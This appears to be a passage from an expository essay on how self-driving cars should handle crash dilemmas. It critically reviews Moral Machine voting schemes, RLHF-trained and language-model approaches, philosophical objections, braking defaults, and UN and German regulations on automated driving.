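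Dong and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data. They treated each of 137 countries as one voter, with weights fitted to that country's answers, and ran 60 simulated elections, each on 100 randomly generated policies. In every election, the basic rule permitted at least one policy that most countries disapproved of, while the second rule never permitted one.

However, simple majority approval also did well in this test, never permitting a policy that the basic veto would have blocked. One likely reason is that countries mostly differ in how strongly they hold the same preferences, and every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. Another is that the researchers had combined each country's answers into one set of weights before the vote, so minorities within a country had no vote of their own.

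A test with individual voters would be more informative. When the researchers used the views of 301 people about who should receive a kidney, majority approval in 37 of 60 elections permitted at least one option that the basic veto would have blocked. A veto might therefore matter for cars too, if individuals held it instead of countries. The researchers assume that voters are honest and have not yet studied whether their rules reward lying.

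### Learning from two raters

The voting system requires engineers to list the relevant features and add them up. *The Ethical Decision Head* uses a more flexible method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and a "reward model" learns to predict which output they will prefer. The main program then learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

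The researchers, from Stony Brook University, wrote 200 crash scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Their software takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, picked the more ethical manoeuvre from each pair they were shown. The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model. It has the same form as the formula for the drivers in virtual reality, but it scores manoeuvres instead of obstacles. These learned scores made up 70% of the reward the software tried to maximise, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

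The researchers also wrote a codebook that gives the "correct" manoeuvre in each scenario under two theories. The utilitarian answer is whichever manoeuvre injures the fewest pedestrians. This means swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

The Kantian answer is always to stay on course. Software can give that answer without any information about the road, so the researchers treat it only as a check that the training works. The answer also rests on a doubtful reading of Kant, whose duty not to use people gives no reason to favor the lane the car is already in.

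After two million training steps with human feedback, the software gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would be correct in half of the full set of scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the software directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve and cannot be the score from a single run through the 40 test scenarios, which would be a multiple of 2.5%.

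The researchers conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the software faithfully learned this preference. They report that it chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties in about half the scenarios. They think such training teaches ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it.

Much of their evidence fits a more ordinary explanation, that the reward model overfitted by picking up accidental patterns in a small set of comparisons. One of their graphs shows the reward model's score levelling off while the true utilitarian score keeps falling, and the caption attributes this to overfitting to "human preference noise". Another shows that the software did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously explain this, because it should depend on what lies in each direction.

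The utilitarian answers are also based only on pedestrians, so software that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would often match them. Raters who admired sacrifice should therefore have raised the software's accuracy. The researchers mention omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. That could explain why the software often stayed on course, but it differs from admiring a driver who swerves into a wall.

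The paper doesn't report how often the two raters chose the sacrifice, which would help decide between these explanations. Overfitting seems more likely to be the main cause, although the raters may also have preferred heroism somewhat. The researchers acknowledge that two people cannot represent the public.

If a larger experiment showed that people reject the utilitarian answers, the software's low accuracy would mean that it had learned well from the raters' answers, because the score measures agreement with a codebook that the raters never saw. Someone would still have to decide whether the car should follow the codebook or the raters.

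### Asking a language model

Language models have already learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, so a designer might ask one what the car should do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave crash dilemmas to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and to two versions they had trained further on examples from economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea the researchers take from Kant.

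Both trained versions consistently answered that cars should save more lives. The self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when family members would be at risk, much like those of the Americans in Bonnefon's surveys. The Kantian version gave the same answer whoever was in the car. The original GPT-4o always gave answers that favoured other people over itself.

A small set of examples about games was therefore enough to change a model's answers about cars. Newer models may answer differently, but their answers will also depend on their training. A carmaker that relied on a language model would partly adopt the values of the company that built the model.

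Lu and colleagues and the Stony Brook researchers each call one of their systems Kantian. Lu and colleagues' system favors saving more lives, while the Stony Brook system stays on course whoever is in the way. In both cases, the Kantianism comes from a rule the researchers wrote, and the two rules give a car opposite instructions.

### From what people prefer to what is right

In a 2020 article summarised in Rigley's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), Hubert Etienne raises an objection that better data and a fairer average would not answer. The Moral Machine was designed to describe what people think is ethical, but Noothigattu's team used the same answers to decide what cars should do. The fact that most people would spare the young does not show that a car ought to.

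Etienne adds that the visitors gave first reactions rather than considered opinions. He writes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". People's opinions may also change. A car built today on the 2017 averages would follow the views of visitors who had mostly never seen a driverless car.

Noothigattu and colleagues offer an approximation for cases where nobody can agree on the right principle, and they expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out. That is a reasonable expectation for random mistakes. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The preference for sparing high-status people, which visitors largely disowned when they saw the sliders,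 was probably a shared mistake of this kind, so asking another million people would not have removed it.

Etienne also objects that people do not vote on whom to save in a car crash. They reason and argue, and each is entitled to an opinion. That is true of a driver in an emergency, but democracies vote, at least through representatives, on speed limits and other rules that affect who gets hurt. They normally debate these rules first, which the Moral Machine's visitors did not do. Feffer and colleagues recommend that people discuss their differences as well as vote.

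His last worry is that responsibility breaks down when a machine that is not a moral agent makes ethical decisions. The prior-choice argument helps here, because a company that installs the public's average weights has chosen to do so and is as responsible for them as if its engineers had made them up. The practical danger is that the company will blame a million anonymous voters.

### Dilemmas as test questions

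*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) criticises the use of moral dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark in machine learning is a set of data together with a way of scoring a program on it. For example, image software might label 85% of a set of photographs correctly. This score is meaningful because the labels can be checked against what the photographs show. In a benchmark made from the Moral Machine, the "correct" label is whatever most visitors chose, so a high score shows only that the program's choices match theirs.

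LaCroix calls using those answers to teach a car moral values a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to be difficult and use them to find out which details change people's reactions. Foot used trams to study the ethics of abortion because few people have strong feelings about trams. According to LaCroix, the trolley cases show only that if someone has certain intuitions, a particular distinction explains them, which doesn't establish which way anyone should steer.

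Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the closest thing to ethics anyone could measure. LaCroix grants this but considers it beside the point, because researchers tend to present a measure of acceptance as a measure of ethics. A company could then advertise a car as ethical because it did well on trolley problems. The 98.2% from the voting system would be easy to misuse this way.

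LaCroix goes too far in saying that moral dilemmas have no right answers. Foot thought it obvious what the tram driver should do, and killing five people to spare a cat would be wrong under any sensible theory. A benchmark of such easy cases could catch broken software. A benchmark can also test whether software follows a rule people have already adopted, as the Stony Brook codebook does, but it cannot show that the rule is good.

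### Letting opinions, theories and rights correct one another

Paulo and Kirchmair want to use public opinion without simply obeying it. According to Hölzer, their 2025 book adopts collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method that the philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane proposed in 2021. The method develops Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever seems less defensible until they fit together. The collective version uses public judgments from surveys and is meant to justify a policy in a democracy.

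Anyone applying the method must first choose which moral theories to include. Savulescu and colleagues favour theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, but would balance them against widely shared public values, because theories can lack public support and popular values can be harmful. The next choice is which survey answers to admit. Savulescu and colleagues accept only "laundered" preferences, from studies designed to reduce bias, for instance by offering equal treatment as an option. Hölzer would also exclude answers about things that cars cannot detect. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a third element.

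Applied to the Moral Machine's results, the method might work as follows:

- **Social status.** Visitors favoured people of high status, but most respondents in later surveys chose equal treatment when they could. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as social origin. The preference drops out.
- **Numbers.** Support for saving more people survives the option of equal treatment. Utilitarians agree with it, and so does Foot when the driver must hit someone. This counts against a theory on which numbers never matter. But many deontologists would object to killing a bystander on the pavement, so the rule might cover only people whom the car already endangers.
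- **Age.** Survey answers change with the wording. Utilitarians can argue that children have more years to lose, while a defender of equal rights can answer that the law should protect every life equally. The three elements do not converge.

This improves on averaging, because each conclusion comes with reasons that people can dispute. It also answers Etienne's main objection, since nobody infers what is right from survey results alone. But the method does not specify how far a theory should give way to public opinion, or the reverse, and choosing which theories and studies to use is itself a moral choice. Two careful committees could reach different conclusions about age, and a committee that disliked a popular view could find some reason to exclude it.

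If designers remove age, sex, fitness and status from the voting system, the car has much less to learn, because the system's 20 character types reduce to people and animals. Each visitor's model then needs about five weights instead of 23, and 14 answers would give much better estimates of them. However, the car would mainly learn to spare people before pets and more people before fewer, and an engineer could have written those rules without any data.

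Surveys could contribute more by asking about the probabilities and degrees of harm that the Moral Machine left out. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that cars could follow ethical and legal principles first and use the public's choice only where those principles don't give an answer. How many serious injuries are as bad as one death is a good question to put to the public, because many people accept that there is such a number and disagree only about its size.

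Suppose five people answer 5, 8, 10, 20 and 50. The mean is 18.6 and the median is 10. If the last person exaggerates and says 5,000, the mean rises above 1,000 but the median stays at 10, so for a single number the median is much harder to manipulate. The choice between them matters even when the answers are honest. In the earlier example of braking or swerving, a car using the median would brake towards the two pedestrians, and a car using the mean would swerve into the wall.

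## Whether cars can avoid comparing lives

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and recommends that cars have no ethics setting at all. Unlike every proposal so far, his would give the car no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

### The case for no ethics setting

Bracanović argues by elimination that cars should have no setting for choosing between lives. He holds that any such setting causes "moral damage", meaning it violates principles central to deontology and utilitarianism, and that a car without one causes no comparable damage. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives than no setting, but he claims that having no setting would save more lives than personal settings and offers the best ratio of lives saved to moral damage.

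Bracanović would reject an ethics setting even if cars without one eliminated 80% of road deaths and adding one would eliminate the other 20%. This is partly because societies already reject some ways of saving lives, such as torturing kidnappers and paying ransoms.

This supposition greatly overstates the benefit of ethics settings, because a setting only affects who dies, and how many, when the car cannot save everyone. If 1,000 people a year died before, 200 would still die with no setting. Suppose 20 of those deaths happen in dilemma cases and a rule of saving the greater number would halve them. The rule would then save 10 people a year, and Bracanović would have to justify losing those 10 rather than 200, which is easier than the task he sets himself but still not easy.

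His claim that having no setting is better than having personal settings is less convincing. A selfish setting still favours avoiding most crashes, since they endanger the car's passengers too. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner caused about half as much harm as the planner with no term for risk. The second planner is not quite the car Bracanović wants, because a car could try to avoid every collision without ranking the people it might hit. But he does not say what his car should do when it cannot avoid them all. It could brake in its lane, choose a path at random or minimise the chance of hitting anyone, and each would kill different people.

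Bracanović also compares cars with autonomous weapons. Many people oppose these weapons because they could kill civilians by mistake, so he thinks it unrealistic to expect people to accept cars that choose innocent victims on purpose. The comparison also counts against the cars he favors, since they too will kill innocent people by mistake.

### Braking as the default

Hölzer argues that braking "must be the default response" in a crash, and he bases this on uncertainty rather than dignity. Swerving on a real road can fail, although trolley cases assume that redirecting the vehicle works. A car that swerves exposes people in the next lane to a new danger. Its sensors may have missed some of them, and the others may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer concludes that swerving is legitimate only if the system can reliably estimate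 the added risk and tell whether it is acceptable.

He also argues that if dilemmas do occur, someone has most likely broken the law, and that it is questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. This may be right about an adult who runs across a motorway, but few people would hold a small child to the same standard. The argument also does not cover the taxi from the first section, whose brakes failed.

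Hölzer discloses that he works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, and states that he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and that the views are his own. A braking rule would suit a carmaker, since it is easier to program, test and defend in court than a rule for weighing lives. It would also almost never require a car to sacrifice its passengers. This is a reason to check whether the uncertainty favours braking, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

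Braking by default only partly avoids comparing lives. A car that brakes hard may not stop in time, and the driver behind may not either. Steering avoided most of the collisions in Arab and colleagues' simulations, and the Tesla robotaxi that swerved around falling cyclists might have hit one of them if it had only braked. Hölzer proposes braking as a default, so his cars could still swerve when the way is clear enough, but somebody has to decide how clear it must be.

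### Who bears the harm when a car brakes

In the earlier example of braking or swerving, a car that brakes puts its passenger in no danger and gives each of the two pedestrians an 8% risk of dying. A braking rule will usually protect passengers and people on the pavement while putting the risk on whoever is in the road, often someone on foot or on a bicycle. A designer who knows this and installs the rule has chosen in advance who bears the harm. As Contissa and colleagues argued, programming a car to stay on course is as deliberate as programming it to swerve.

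Defenders of a rule that cars brake rather than swerve can accept that the rule may decide who dies and still deny that anyone has compared lives. The car doesn't need to assign moral weights to people, and it brakes the same way whether there is one person ahead or five. A legislator might adopt the rule because she thinks nobody may redirect a danger onto an uninvolved person, without estimating how many people the rule would kill. Similarly, a clinic that treats patients in order of arrival may decide who dies without judging that anyone's life matters more.

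That reply is good but incomplete. Anyone might arrive early at a clinic, while the burden of a braking rule falls predictably on pedestrians and cyclists. If records showed that many more of them died under the rule than would under a more flexible one, the legislator would have to decide whether her principle justified the additional deaths. She could still defend the rule, but she would need a reason other than that the car doesn't compare lives.

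### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. According to Hölzer, it permits evasive steering under three conditions:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe for the vehicle's occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the vehicle's predicted path.
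- It does not force another vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably.

Hölzer notes that asking a person to take over moments before a collision is pointless, so even a Level 3 car has to decide for itself in an emergency. He expects the rules for Level 3 systems to influence how more automated cars develop.

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving applies to Level 4 vehicles, which need no human standing by. It requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

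- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives the highest priority to human life.
- If it cannot avoid harm to human life, it does not weigh people further by their personal characteristics.

The third requirement excludes most of the preferences recorded in the Moral Machine experiment, including those for young, fit and high-status people. It does not clearly forbid choosing by the number of people at risk, because being one of five is not a personal characteristic. Being inside the car may not be one either, so it is debatable whether a manufacturer may favour its passengers. Kirchmair concludes that the Act contains some important elements but regulates dilemmas too little to serve as a model for Europe or the United States.

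Newer rules set a general safety standard. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk (law firm Shoosmiths, *UN automated driving regulation*).

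Manufacturers submit a "safety case", a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, for an authority or assessor to review, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do not have to pass a fixed set of tests. European Union approval rules for fully automated vehicles similarly require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard.

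This yardstick works well for ordinary driving, where people broadly agree on what a careful driver does, but they don't agree about dilemmas. A careful driver whose brakes fail might swerve, freeze or shut her eyes, and courts would probably excuse all three. Under proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer is asked to explain how it determines and applies the standard, and no approach is presumed to be better. Two manufacturers could therefore build cars that behave differently in the same dilemma and each offer a reasonable explanation.

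Earlier UN benchmarks avoid comparing lives by testing situations in which nobody's interests conflict. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) points out that the UN's models of a competent driver cover events such as another car cutting in or the car ahead slowing down. Everyone benefits if the vehicle handles these events well, so a car could outperform the models in every such test with any ethics setting or none at all.

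### Whether the rules can become code

None of these laws provides the numbers that a vehicle's planning software requires. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair examine what German and EU law would require of a vehicle in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical considerations conflict. They find the rules incomplete and exceptionally vague. Legislators wrote them for human readers, who can interpret abstract phrases, and overlooked that a vehicle perceives its surroundings imperfectly and predicts only probabilities. The researchers argue that the rules can be translated into code in so many ways that they do not meaningfully limit what a vehicle does. Manufacturers will then decide how to translate them, although the researchers think private companies should not make such decisions.

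Regulation 157 shows how this can happen. Its first condition requires swerving to be "at least as safe" as braking. Suppose a programmer applied that condition to the earlier example, in which braking endangers two pedestrians and swerving endangers the passenger.

| Reading of "at least as safe" | Braking | Swerving | May the car swerve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more expected deaths in total | 0.16 | 0.15 | Yes |
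| No more expected harm in total, 10 injuries to a death | 0.208 | 0.210 | No |
| No higher risk of death for any individual | Passenger 0 | Passenger 0.15 | No |

The wording fits all three readings. The first two are utilitarian computations with different moral weights. The third forbids any swerve that makes anyone less safe, so a car following it would never sacrifice its passenger or a bystander to save a crowd.

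The second condition also needs a numerical threshold. If the software represents each road user's future position by a bell curve, the chance of a collision is never exactly zero, so the condition, taken literally, would forbid every swerve. In practice, a programmer would choose a threshold, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million.

The German Act gives human life the highest priority, which raises similar questions. If this means that no number of injuries can outweigh even a small risk of death, the car in the example should swerve. If it means only that life counts for more than anything else, the answer again depends on how much more. Hölzer thinks that the Act and Regulation 157 converge, because both aim to minimise harm and both require the car to foresee the result of a swerve. They do share that aim, but on some readings one would require this car to swerve and the other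 would require it not to.

Sütfeld and colleagues overstate the problem if they mean that the rules have no effect. A ban on weighing people by age or sex is easy to implement because engineers can leave those inputs out, and an inspector can check whether they have. Regulators could make the other rules more precise by publishing a threshold for collision risk and stating whether "at least as safe" applies to each person or to the total. They would then make the comparison that the present wording leaves to manufacturers.

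### How often dilemma cases arise

All this would matter less if dilemmas were rare. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, write that trolley problems "rarely happen in daily driving". This is plausible, but they support it by citing other papers on driving ethics and give no crash data.

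The Google, Tesla and Uber crashes that Nyholm recounts did not involve choices between people, but three cases from 2016 to 2018 are too few to show how often such choices arise.

Even a long driving record without a dilemma case would not rule out thousands of such cases a year across a country. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Suppose, for illustration, that no dilemma case occurred in 200 million of those miles. If an event has not happened in $n$ miles, a standard statistical rule says its rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per mile, at 95% confidence. Here that is about one dilemma case every 67 million miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so if all of that driving were like Waymo's, there could still be as many as 45,000 dilemma cases a year.

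Crash totals also leave out most of what an investigator would need to recognise a dilemma case. A crash record lists what the car hit, but not necessarily the other paths it could have taken or the people it would have hit on them. If a car hits a cyclist to avoid a van full of people, the total goes up by one injured cyclist, just as it would if the car had never detected her. The new UN rules require data recording, according to The Straits Times. The recordings would help most if they included the paths the planner rejected and its risk estimate for each.

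A fall in total casualties does not show who benefited, so regulators need separate figures for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Even these figures would not show whether a car had favoured one group, since pedestrians may do worse because the car protects its passengers first or because pedestrians have no airbags.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Even if dilemma cases are rare, cars still trade one person's safety against another's whenever they choose a speed or a position in the lane. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road, leaving a wider gap makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic.

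Suppose a country's autonomous vehicles overtake cyclists a billion times a year. With a gap of one metre, they kill 20 cyclists and 10 people in oncoming cars. With a gap of a metre and a half, they kill 10 cyclists and 15 people in oncoming cars. These numbers are invented, but some such trade-off exists on any narrow road. The wider gap saves ten cyclists but kills five more people in oncoming cars, although no single overtaking is a dilemma case. With the narrower gap, the chance that anyone dies in any one overtaking is 3 in 100 million.

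A braking default does not help when a car passes a cyclist, because there is no emergency. Removing the ethics setting does not help either, since the car still has to leave some gap. Bracanović could reply that choosing a gap does not mean choosing one life over another, because nobody can tell which cyclist or driver will die. Many deontologists would agree that imposing a tiny risk on someone differs from steering a car at them. But over a billion manoeuvres, the gap affects how many cyclists die as surely as a rule for crashes would. Anyone who accepts that engineers may choose the gap also accepts that they may trade some people's risks against others'.

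Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about a choice of this kind. They found the experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, through their own networks and referrals. The experts watched a video in which an automated vehicle taking someone to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for the moment. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why.

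Some experts also volunteered what the car ought to do. Only one, the sole specialist in automated vehicle law, wanted it to stay behind the cyclist. Several others wanted it to overtake, even if that meant crossing the line, because following closely makes the cyclist uncomfortable, holds up traffic and frustrates passengers. One expert expected the car to stay back because overtaking was risky, while another thought overtaking was safer because it avoided disrupting traffic. Suryana and colleagues conclude that cars should put safety first and may sometimes break a traffic rule when following it would undermine other important values.

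The interviews are better evidence of which reasons experts consider than of what cars should do. In the questions they analysed, the researchers did not directly ask what the car should do, and several experts assumed a human driver would take over, which is impossible in a driverless taxi. The scenario also described no oncoming driver, who would be most likely to object to a car on the wrong side of the road.

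Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues turned similar reasons into software. They start from the idea of meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons and requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. Their supervisor program gives the car's behaviour three scores between 0 and 1:

- The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line.
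- The cyclist's score falls when the car is closer than 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls when the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a search for a new path, and the planner may then penalize crossing the line less than before.

The researchers tested this in a simulation of a single narrow road with a cyclist. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped while the car overtook and then recovered. A companion paper, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025),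 uses people's reasons to evaluate planned paths in other routine situations, such as crossing an empty junction.

The scores make it easier to see why the car changed its plan than a single total would. But the supervisor only detects that someone's score is too low. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons, and they leave the choice among alternative paths to later work. In the simulation, the car broke a rule meant to protect other people because its driver had waited too long, and an oncoming driver would have had no score.

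The scores also contain moral weights. Once the car is over the centre line, the policymaker's score is $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the distance over the line in metres. After the first 10 seconds, the driver's score is $e^{-0.2t}$, where $t$ is the additional waiting time in seconds. The researchers use 0.2 as the constant in both formulas and note that it can be adjusted. With that value, driving one metre into the oncoming lane lowers the policymaker's score as much as waiting one more second behind a bicycle lowers the driver's.
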